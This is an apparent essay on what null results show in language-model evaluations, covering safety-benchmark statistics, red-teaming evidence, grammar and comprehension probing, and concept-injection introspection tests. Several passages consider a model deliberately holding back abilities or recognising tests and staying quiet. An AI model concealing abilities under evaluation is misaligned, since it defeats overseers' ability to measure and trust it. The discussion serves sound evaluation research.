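More trials help when a system will eventually show the sign. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers gave models the same prompts repeatedly and counted unsafe replies. The estimated failure rate was near zero with few samples per prompt, rose with more samples, and levelled off after a moderate number. About 5.5% of replies were unsafe even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. A single refusal would therefore have been weak evidence that a model was safe.

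### 520 prompts and no harmful answer

Safety benchmarks produce many nulls of this kind. AdvBench, for example, is a set of 520 prompts that try to get a model to produce harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance that a model would have a clean run, with no harmful answers, on a benchmark of that size. The chance is $0.99^{520}$, or about 0.5%, if the model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts, and $0.999^{520}$, or about 59.4%, if it does so for 0.1% of them. A clean run is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. To bring the chance of a clean run below 5%, testers need 299 prompts if the harm rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

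Those percentages are the probability of a clean run given a harm rate. To say how far a clean run should move someone's beliefs, Kaur compares each rate with one half as high, since safety reports often claim to have halved the rate of harm. The likelihood ratio for 0.1% against 0.05% is

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520}\approx 0.77.$$

If the two rates start out equally likely, a clean run lowers the probability of the worse one only to about 44%. For 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%. If the alternative were instead a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratios would equal the chances of a clean run at the worse rates, 0.59 and 0.005.

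Kaur also finds that, when comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers in 520. But one reproducible example is enough to show that the model can produce a particular harmful answer, however many clean runs there are.

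All these figures assume that the 520 prompts are approximately independent trials, but benchmark prompts usually aren't. Designers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will tend to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the formula raises the chance of a clean run at a 1% harm rate from 0.5% to about 21%. This estimate is rough because the correction was designed for estimating variances, but clustering always makes an undeserved clean run more likely.

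Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. In a document on its Claude 2 model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the document doesn't give the number of such responses. Readers therefore can't work out the share of responses that were judged more harmful, which is closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts.

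The formula also covers red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model misbehave. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative numbers, that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, and matching it in the 0.1%-against-0.05% benchmark would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five independent failed campaigns together are slightly weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as one trial, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the previous answer.

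Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company that may benefit if people come to value skilled probing over fixed benchmarks. The calculations don't depend on that affiliation, since anyone can repeat them. The harm rates used in them are a weaker point. The paper acknowledges that it assumes these rates, because developers have published few good estimates.

### When a study finds no difference

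Many studies compare two conditions instead of counting signs in one. For example, they test whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think it is being tested, or whether a new model is safer than the old one. They usually use a significance test, which reports a difference if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. "Rarely" normally means less than 5% of the time, so the false-positive rate is 5%. The sensitivity of a comparison is called its statistical power, which is the probability that the study will detect a difference of a stated size if it exists.

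Power is often low when the behaviour is rare. Kaur's simulation gives a 22.6% chance of finding a significant difference between two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5% when each answers 520 prompts. A null result therefore has a likelihood ratio of $(1-0.226)/(1-0.05)$, about 0.81, and would lower a 50% belief in an improvement of this size only to 45%. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. The same 520 prompts can still be enough to put a useful limit on one model's harm rate, because comparing two uncertain rates is harder than limiting one.

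Researchers often report a non-significant result as "no effect". *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, written for life scientists, calls this a fundamental misinterpretation and suggests that it persists partly because people need a way to show that an effect is negligible. A significance test can't show that, but an equivalence test can if the researchers first decide how small a difference would have to be for them to ignore it.

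*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a common version that uses two one-sided tests. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference worth caring about. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference of $+\Delta$ or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a difference of $-\Delta$ or less. If the data rule out both, researchers can conclude that any remaining difference is too small to matter, though no statistical test of a sample can show that it is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. On a 100-millimetre scale for lower back pain, patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same once the difference reaches 9 millimetres, so a trial might treat any smaller difference as negligible.

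Suppose Birch's laboratory finds that the model refuses requests 1 percentage point more often in staged conversations than in ordinary ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 2 points less to 4 points more. The difference is not significant, because the interval includes zero. If the laboratory had decided in advance that only a difference of at least 5 points mattered, it could report equivalence, because the whole interval is within 5 points of zero. If a difference of 3 points mattered, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval extends to 4. The laboratory has to choose the limit before it sees the data, or it could pick one wide enough to contain the interval.

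Equivalence tests prevent readers from mistaking a small, noisy study for proof of no difference, but they don't help when the study has measured the wrong thing. In Ferrara's experiment, the yes-or-no answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never varied, so with enough trials an equivalence test would have correctly shown that they didn't differ, whatever the equivalence limit. A reader might then have concluded that the model carried no usable information about the alteration, even though its confidence did separate altered runs from sham ones.

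### Does this make the property impossible to disprove?

Someone who believes a model has a hidden ability could use all this to explain away every failure. If the model says nothing, they can say it is deliberately holding back, and if a second test finds nothing, they can say that test was insensitive too. Critics can fairly object that no result would count against such a belief.

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" encourages the habit. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to geologists of the 1890s who were arguing about how foreign rocks had reached parts of Britain. One writer denied that a glacier had carried them because he could not see the ridge of debris it should have left. In reply, Thomas Sheppard quoted the slogan and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. But two years later Bell himself argued from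 missing evidence. Some geologists thought the sea had once covered the land and floating ice had dropped the rocks as it melted. Bell answered that the sea "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities", and that hardly any had turned up.

Bell was not necessarily inconsistent. According to Brewer, the philosopher Elliott Sober later used probability to show when such an argument works. Missing evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis if that evidence would very likely have turned up were the hypothesis true. If it was always unlikely to turn up, its absence still counts, but so little that people say it doesn't count at all. Palaeontologists long believed that the coelacanth, a fish, was extinct because they had no fossils of it from after the Cretaceous period. The gap was weaker evidence than they thought, and a live coelacanth was caught off South Africa in 1938.

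Sober's answer applies directly to tests of language models. A null from a test with 95% sensitivity and no false positives cuts the odds that the property is present to a twentieth of what they were, and anyone who accepts those figures has to accept the result. Nulls from weaker tests can add up. Five nulls from tests with 38% sensitivity that miss the property for unrelated reasons would lower a 50% probability to about 8%. To resist these conclusions, a believer would have to say that the property never shows up on any test, or keep lowering the supposed sensitivity after each null. Stating the sensitivity and the evidence for it before the test prevents such revisions.

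A believer who gives a success much more weight than a failure isn't necessarily being unfair either. If a test has 38% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result raises the probability of the property from 50% to 97%, while a null lowers it from 50% to only 39%. This does not break the rule that Rushing defended, because both results count, though the null counts for less. The null is also the more common result.

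Geologists disagree about when plate tectonics, the movement of the large plates that make up the Earth's surface, began. Certain rocks that may form only where plates move are almost entirely missing from before about a billion years ago, and Robert Stern concludes that the modern movement of plates had not yet begun. Traces that old are generally unlikely to survive, so on Sober's account their absence should count for little. Brewer thinks this account is incomplete and argues that geologists should treat the absence as evidence anyway, because people who favour an earlier date then have to explain it. Some have suggested that erosion destroyed the rocks, and others that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster or never formed them. Researchers can investigate each explanation.

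This is good advice about what to study next, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe the hypothesis. Stern also has arguments that don't rest on the gap alone. For instance, he argues that since traces of plate movement survive from before and after one quiet period, traces from the period itself should have survived too. In effect, he is arguing that the rock record was sensitive enough for the absence to count. Critics can reply that something unusual may have destroyed the rocks from that period, but then they need evidence that it did. Someone who says that Alder recognised the tests and kept quiet needs evidence too. The claim may be true, but it predicts what a different kind of test would find, so it can be checked.

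## Can the wording, answer format or scoring hide an ability?

A different kind of test may reveal an ability that one test missed. Researchers have tried this most thoroughly with grammar. Language models compute probabilities for words, so researchers can check whether a model assigns higher probabilities to grammatical sentences without asking it about grammar. They have since found similar discrepancies between tests of confidence and of reading comprehension. Changing the question, the conditions or the scoring eliminated some of the failures but not others.

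### Asking a model about grammar

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of finding out what a model has learned about English. For example, a model that has learned how verbs agree with their subjects should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular. A researcher can read those two probabilities directly, or can quote the words to the model and ask which word is most likely to come next. Linguists call such a question metalinguistic because it is about language. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. But answering it also requires the model to interpret the question and apply it to the quoted words.

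For a whole sentence, the direct measurement multiplies the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so long sentences tend to be less probable than short ones, whether or not they are grammatical. Rare words also tend to lower the probability. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in the feature being tested, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

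Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow or an interview), judging single sentences, and picking the better of two sentences. For each task, they compared a direct measurement with three wordings of a question. The direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every case. The answers to the questions also agreed less with it as the task and wording moved further from predicting the next word.

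Even when Hu and Levy asked the models a question, they scored the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", instead of having the model write one, so random sampling and unreadable replies can't explain these results. They conclude that a negative result from a metalinguistic question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of grammatical knowledge. The six models are now obsolete, and the study gave them no worked examples, which might have helped them answer the questions.

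The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model's failures show a lack of competence. He reasoned that a person who slips on a difficult sentence can recover with more time, but extra time doesn't help a model because it computes its next-word probabilities the same way every time. Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence could be the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance could be how it responds to a prompt. They add that models often correct their errors when they see examples or write out their reasoning first. Reasoning models have since made Katzir's point about time hard to defend.

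Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether extra task demands lower performance more in weaker models, as they do in young children. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word. Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking a model a question with measuring its probabilities directly. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared the answers a model wrote with the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers.

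Smaller models generally lost more from the demanding format. Hu and Frank measured most of these losses in log odds, $\ln(a/(1-a))$ for an accuracy of $a$, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The relationship between model size and loss was statistically significant in three of the four areas, though only narrowly for grammar ($p=0.046$). They also tested ten versions of one model saved at different points in its training. The less demanding formats gave higher scores earlier, so a researcher who used only the demanding format would have dated the ability too late.

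Two of the model families, Pythia and OLMo, did barely better than guessing when asked which of two sentences was more grammatical. A researcher with only this result could easily have reported that the models had no knowledge of the difference.

### Eighty sentences and a habit of saying yes

In a disputed study, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models (davinci2, davinci3 and ChatGPT) whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. Half of them were. The researchers put every sentence to every model ten times, and 57.2% of the 2,400 answers were right. No model did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and the answers often changed between repetitions. The researchers took these results as a reason to doubt that such models have anything like human competence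 in language.

Most of the answers were yes, including 89.1% of davinci3's. Since only half the sentences were grammatical, davinci3 must have said yes to at least 78% of the ungrammatical ones. Even if every no was correct, it could not have scored above about 61%. It scored 55.6%. The 61% maximum is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the study, but Dentella and colleagues also attribute the model's excellent results on grammatical sentences to its bias towards yes.

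Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-examined the result. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The grammatical version had the higher probability all or nearly all of the time for every type of sentence except centre embedding, in which clauses sit inside other clauses, as in "The book that the student who the teacher praised had borrowed was missing a page". People also did badly on those sentences, getting 47.1% right. For the other sentences, the probabilities also partly predicted which ones people would accept. The correlation between how surprising a sentence was, relative to its partner, and how many people accepted it was −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

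Hu and colleagues also changed the question, giving four models the instructions that people had seen. In the original study, people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models had given free-form replies. With the new instructions, the bias towards yes disappeared in all the models except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than people by the original study's answer key, but davinci2 and davinci3 stayed close to chance.

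Davinci3 is the most informative of the four. It no longer had the bias but still could not identify which sentences were grammatical, so the bias was not the whole reason for its failure. Yet it had assigned higher probability to the grammatical version of almost every pair outside centre embedding, which shows that it had learned the distinction but could not report it when asked.

### Does an easier measure test a weaker property?

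Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the new analysis had replaced absolute judgements of single sentences with relative judgements of pairs. They are right that the two differ. A model could rank every pair correctly and still be unable to sort a mixed set of sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, because a long grammatical sentence may be less probable than a short ungrammatical one.

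The objection does not apply to the retest with the human instructions, which asked for absolute judgements of single sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 passed that retest. For the older models, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from comparing pairs and how much from no longer having to answer a question.

In earlier experiments, Hu and Levy asked models about sentences both one at a time and in pairs. Every model that did better than chance was more accurate with pairs, so comparison does make the task easier, as Leivada and colleagues would expect. But even when the question showed the model both sentences, direct measurement was usually more accurate than asking, so comparison can't account for the whole difference between the two methods.

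A more lenient measure can also make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. One reasoning test that Hu and Frank used has problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat, many people first think the coat costs 3 dollars, but it costs 1.50. Under the more lenient measure, a model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they had a much stronger preference for answers that were neither. They may have avoided the usual mistake only because they had not learned the shortcut that leads to it, so passing is poor evidence of careful reasoning.

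Choosing from a list isn't always easier for a model. Hu and Frank mention work by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing between them, and suggest this may be because the wrong options were designed to be hard to reject.

Hu and Frank argue that a test can be made less demanding without becoming more lenient. Larger numbers make a sum harder, but putting the same sum in a story only adds reading, so removing the story leaves the arithmetic unchanged. This argument works well when the extra demand is clearly separate from the ability, as reading is from addition. The separation is less clear for grammar, because people who ask whether a model "knows" grammar may mean that it follows the rules or that it can tell whether a sentence breaks them.

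*Language in vivo vs. in silico* defends the second kind of test, prompting a model for a judgement, on the grounds that it continues a decades-old practice of asking people and shows what the model does with language in a form that can be compared with human answers. That is a good reason to keep asking such questions, but it does not make a wrong answer evidence about everything the model has learned. The minimal pairs refute the claim that davinci3 had learned nothing that distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical English. Davinci3's failure with the human instructions does support the claim that it could not be trusted to mark a student's grammar, and the minimal pairs are irrelevant to that claim.

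### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Jennifer Hu is an author of all three studies that favour direct measurement here, but a separate group has found a similar gap in a different kind of test. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published data on people. In one test, the model chose between two answers to a question and then rated its confidence. The researchers calculated how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance. People scored 0.714 and the models averaged 0.573.

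Hou and colleagues then reran 51 of the models and recorded the probabilities of the two possible answers. In the 41 models with enough usable data, these probabilities scored 0.763 at separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence on the same questions, and they did better in 39 of the 41. The researchers decided what counted as enough data only after seeing the results, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Across all 48 models for which they could calculate it, the figure was 0.705, still close to the human level.

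They conclude that the models had a signal of correctness but conveyed it badly in their verbal reports. The objection about weaker properties applies here too, because a difference in probabilities is not the same as confidence that a model can act on. Hou and colleagues accept this, saying that neither measure shows that models use confidence to control their behaviour.

The answer format was a bigger problem in a test that used bets. The models sorted strings of letters according to a hidden grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. A model that could tell, even roughly, when it was right should have bet more on those answers, but 37 of the 54 models made the same bet every time. One of them, Gemma3 27B, sorted 86.7% of the strings correctly and always bet one sweet.

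To check whether the constant bets showed a lack of insight, the researchers replaced the numbers with the letters A and B and swapped which letter stood for the larger bet. Of the 51 models they reran, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Only seven reliably changed letters to follow the amount. The original test had mostly measured a preference for a label, so the constant bets are almost no evidence about the models' confidence.

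### Giving people and models the same conditions

A comparison with people can also go wrong because the two groups took different tests. In one case, Lampinen gave models a few examples before retesting them on nested sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models did well even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced in the original study.

The dispute about letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet is harder to resolve. Webb and colleagues blamed the models' failures on counting, but people also have to keep track of positions. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that this hinders people less because they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. If counting is the obstacle, models should succeed when something else does the counting. If they still fail, it becomes more likely that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy, as Lewis and Mitchell argue.

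Small changes in presentation can have large effects when a study counts only perfect scores. Hou and colleagues' tests included 14 questions about stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the questions.

A study of reading comprehension shows how hard it can be to decide which conditions are equal. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the complaint about metalinguistic questions, so they gave seven models and 400 people short texts and asked comprehension questions about them. One text was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary had deceived Lucy. The models as a group performed at chance. GPT-4, the best of them, got 83% right,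 while 51 of the people made no mistakes. The study suggested that models may lack an operation for combining grammar and meaning.

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, thought that the original study had made people look too good and models too bad. They gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and the question together, as in the original study, and got 85.2% right. The others saw the question only after the text had gone, and got 73.0% right. The original figure for people was about 90%, partly because it counted some very easy attention-check questions.

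Rakshit and colleagues prefer to compare models with the people who could not reread, because people normally take in language as it arrives. Two of the original models, GPT-4 and Falcon, did better than those people. But a model has the whole text available when it answers, so the people who could reread are the closer match. Taking the text away from people lowers the score a model has to beat without showing anything new about what the model can do. The people who could reread did better than every model in the original study, so that part of its result still holds for those models. However, two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, did better than both groups of people when Rakshit and colleagues tested them in December 2025.

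The questions also required readers to assume that anything the text didn't mention didn't happen, which ordinary comprehension does not. About 40% of them concerned actions that people often return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. A text might say that Mary kissed Alice and Cleo, and then ask whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't mention it, but a reader who imagines the scene may well say yes. People made more errors on these questions, as did the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini. Such an error may come from a reasonable guess about what people do, so it isn't good evidence that a model can't work out who kissed whom.

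Rakshit and colleagues also measured the probabilities that one of the models, Llama-2-70B, assigned to "Yes" and "No" after each text. The right word was more probable on every question, although the model had answered only 66% correctly in the original study. The weaker-property objection has less force here than it did for grammar, because there are only two possible answers and a system that always picked the more probable one under those conditions would get every question right. The loss must have come from how the original study obtained its answers. One possibility is that earlier questions and repetitions stayed in the conversation, since a model can treat a repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong.

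### When the scoring hides the ability

Suppose the wording is fair and the conditions are equal. The score can still be zero because the marking gives no credit for anything short of perfection. If an answer is $L$ tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is

$$p^L.$$

This falls quickly as answers get longer. The table shows what happens, in an invented example, when answers are 20 tokens long and a test has 50 questions:

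| Accuracy per token | Chance that a whole answer is right | Chance of scoring zero on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 96% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 56% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 82% | practically none |

A model that gets four tokens in five right is more likely than not to score zero. The table also shows how an ability can seem to appear suddenly. If each new model is a little more accurate per token than the last, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Hu and Frank make the related point that the size at which a model first shows an ability depends partly on the format researchers use to test for it. They say this complements earlier findings by Schaeffer and colleagues.

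The independence assumption is only a simplification, because one early mistake, such as forgetting to carry a digit, can spoil everything after it. Partial credit has problems too. A model that guesses each digit of a sum at random will get about a tenth of them right, so a score of 10% would not be evidence that it can add. And a sum with four digits in five correct is useless to someone who wants to pay a bill. A zero under all-or-nothing marking is fair evidence that a model can't add long numbers reliably, but very weak evidence that it has learned nothing about addition. Comparing its digits with random guessing would be a much better test of whether it has learned anything.

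Marking free text introduces human error. The comprehension study had also let models answer at length, and its researchers had marked those answers right or wrong. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to judge 840 of the answers again, and changed a mark only when at least 80% of an answer's judges agreed. They found that 191 answers marked wrong were right, and 54 marked right were wrong. Correcting both kinds of error would raise the models' measured accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

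Some of the original marks were plain mistakes. Falcon correctly said that Andrew was laughed at by Molly, which the text had stated, and got no credit. Other marks are debatable. One text said that Molly saw Mary hugging John and that Mary hugged Molly, and the question was whether Molly hugged John. A model called Mistral replied that the text did not give enough information to tell, and the researchers marked it wrong because the answer key said no. Mistral was logically right, since the text does not rule out a hug, but the key was right under the convention that anything unmentioned did not happen. Mistral's answer shows which convention it followed, but is very weak evidence about whether it understood the text.

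The new marks are also open to doubt. For more than a third of the answers, fewer than 80% of the new judges agreed on a mark, so much of the original scoring remains unsettled.

The answer key may be wrong, or there may be no single right answer. In the original grammar study, the researchers counted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but Hu and colleagues note that 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven sentences that the comprehension study had used to illustrate the models' poor grammar. The average human rating contradicted the key on six of them.

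When GPT-4o was given a neutral request to rate the same sentences, its ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.89 when the model was asked to respond as a linguist who studies how people use language. When it was asked to respond as an expert in formal syntax, it agreed with the key on five of the seven sentences, and so did GPT-5.1. Seven sentences are too few for exact comparisons, but they show that a low score can mean that a model applied a different standard of grammar from the one in the key.

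Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, also found such disagreements in tests of social and moral judgement. They took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One item was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art". The official answer was "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 100 meant definitely supportive.

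A model that answered exactly as people do would therefore seem to fail about three items in ten. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, so the figure can't be applied to mathematics or programming, where answers are usually either right or wrong. On tests of humour, irony or morality, a score well below 100% shows that a model lacks ordinary human judgement only if people score much higher.

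### Failures that survived

Some failures remain even after researchers look for an obstacle. Hou and colleagues used a text version of the n-back test, in which the model sees a series of letters and has to say whether the current letter matches the one a fixed number of places back. For example, in the two-back version, the right answer after G, V and g is "match", because capitals don't matter. People find the test hard because they have to remember the letters, but the models could see all the earlier letters, so they should have had an advantage.

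Even so, the models said "match" to 32.8% of ordinary letters that did not match, compared with 7.1% for people. Hou and colleagues checked whether this came only from models that could not do the task at all. The excess of false alarms was just as large among the 32 models that said "match" significantly more often when there was a match than when there wasn't. It also remained among the nine largest models that answered directly, though its size is uncertain with so few models.

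Another weakness did shrink in larger models. In the Stroop test, people see the name of one colour printed in another and must name the print colour. The text version gave the print colour as a label. When the word and the label conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. Among the nine largest models, the difference from people was small enough to be due to chance. A researcher who tested only small models might have mistaken this distractibility for a permanent feature of language models.

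The n-back result still doesn't prove that models can't compare a letter with an earlier one. Hou and colleagues cite work by Hu and Lewis suggesting that models sometimes fail this test because they misunderstand it, and passing the researchers' check did not require much understanding. Of the 32 models that passed, 19 had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on matches and on non-matches) below 60%. Only three reached 80%, and they were the only models in the study that wrote out their reasoning before answering. They were not the largest models, at 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their training also differed from that of the other models, so writing out their reasoning may not be the only reason they did better. The obvious next test is to let a model that failed work through the letters before it answers.

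## What does it show when a model does not report its own internal state?

A model's answers about its own internal state are harder to check than its answers about whether two letters match, because the tester can see the letters but usually doesn't know what state the model is in. Models have learned from human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can convincingly describe an inner state without being in it. They can also deny a state that they are in. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of the state, which they can get, for example, by creating the state themselves.

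### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection to test whether nine of Anthropic's Claude models could introspect, meaning observe and report on their own internal states.

To represent a concept such as "dust", Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations just before it replied to the prompt "Tell me about dust". He subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". The resulting vector is a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its reply, he multiplied the vector by a number that set its strength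 and added it to the activations at one layer. In control trials, he asked the same question and added nothing.

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness only if its description of its state meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a language model only because its training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
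- Internality: the influence runs inside the model and not through text it has already written. After three sentences about dust, a model could work out that it was preoccupied with dust by reading them.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state before or while it reports it. If someone asks a model what it is thinking about and injects "love", it may start with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" merely because the injection made that word likely.

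Injection works well for testing the first two criteria, because the researcher knows what the state is and can remove it. Lindsey accepts that he has no direct evidence for the fourth. Asking the model whether it detects an injected thought gives indirect evidence, since the model needs some extra step to get from "dust" to "yes, I detect an injected thought".

None of this can be observed directly in a reply, so Lindsey scored replies by four simpler criteria. The model had to say that it detected a thought, say this before mentioning the concept, name the right concept, and stay coherent. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether replies met these criteria.

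Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, passing about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, the publicly released models never claimed to detect anything. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and it did not say yes more often.

Even the best models failed about 80% of the time. They usually denied noticing anything when the injection was weak, and rambled about the concept or wrote nonsense when it was strong. In one trial with "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A scorer would correctly mark this as a failure to report the injection, but the concept had plainly reached the model's output. Lindsey calls such cases clear failures of introspection, but adds that the model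 may have introspected while something else, such as a tendency to refuse, hid it.

The wording of the question also affected the result. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. At that rate, a tester who made ten attempts would have a 66% chance of finding nothing. With the prompt that explained injection and a 20% success rate, the chance would be 11%. Both figures assume that the tester had already found the right layer.

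### No successes in 400 trials

An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which Meta has made available to download. The researcher injected two concepts that had worked on Opus, "love" and "all capitals", at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. Each combination was tried 20 times, for 400 trials in all. None met Lindsey's criteria, and Llama never claimed to detect a thought in 80 control trials.

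At low strengths Llama wrote normally and did not mention the concept. At high strengths it named the concept, but its text became incoherent, with strings such as "caps caps caps". The researcher also tried strengths in between and three other layers, but none worked.

The rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.75%, given no successes in 400 trials. If Llama had succeeded as often as Opus, the chance of 400 failures would have been about $2\times10^{-39}$. The clean control trials put the rate of false claims below about 3.7%, but a model that always answered "no" would have done equally well on them.

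Those calculations assume 400 independent trials, but each concept accounted for 200 of them. If something about the "love" vector made it hard for Llama to detect, all 200 trials with it would probably fail together. The correction for families of similar prompts applies here as well. With 200 trials per concept and a correlation of $\rho$ between trials that share a concept, the number of equivalent independent trials is

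$$\frac{400}{1+199\rho}.$$

| Correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 14% |
| 0.35 | 5.7 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 78% |

The 0.35 is an estimate based on another model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes injecting 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, a much smaller model from Google. The model detected 242 of the concepts fairly often (66.1% of the time on average) and the other 258 rarely (8.8%). The difference between these groups accounts for about 35% of the variation between trials, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

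Nobody knows whether Llama's correlation is similar. The 400 failures rule out a success rate as high as Opus's 20% if the correlation is only 0.1, but not if it is similar. Spreading the same number of trials over more concepts would have been much more informative. With eight trials on each of 50 concepts, the upper bound on Llama's success rate would have been about 2.6% even at a correlation of 0.35.

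The researcher also had to store Llama's parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit to fit the model on rented hardware, which may have changed how it responded to the injections. The injection software probably also differed from Anthropic's. Running the same set-up on a model known to pass would have been a good check on both, but the researcher describes no such run. Ferrara's null result on altered computation was stronger in this respect, because a specially trained copy passed the same test. The Llama result is good evidence that these two injections did not produce the report Lindsey was looking for, but much weaker evidence that the model can't introspect.

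The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The Gemma results make this doubtful. Gemma has a fifteenth as many parameters as Llama and comes from a different company, yet it sometimes detected and named injected concepts. The two studies scored replies slightly differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

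### A signal that fades before the answer

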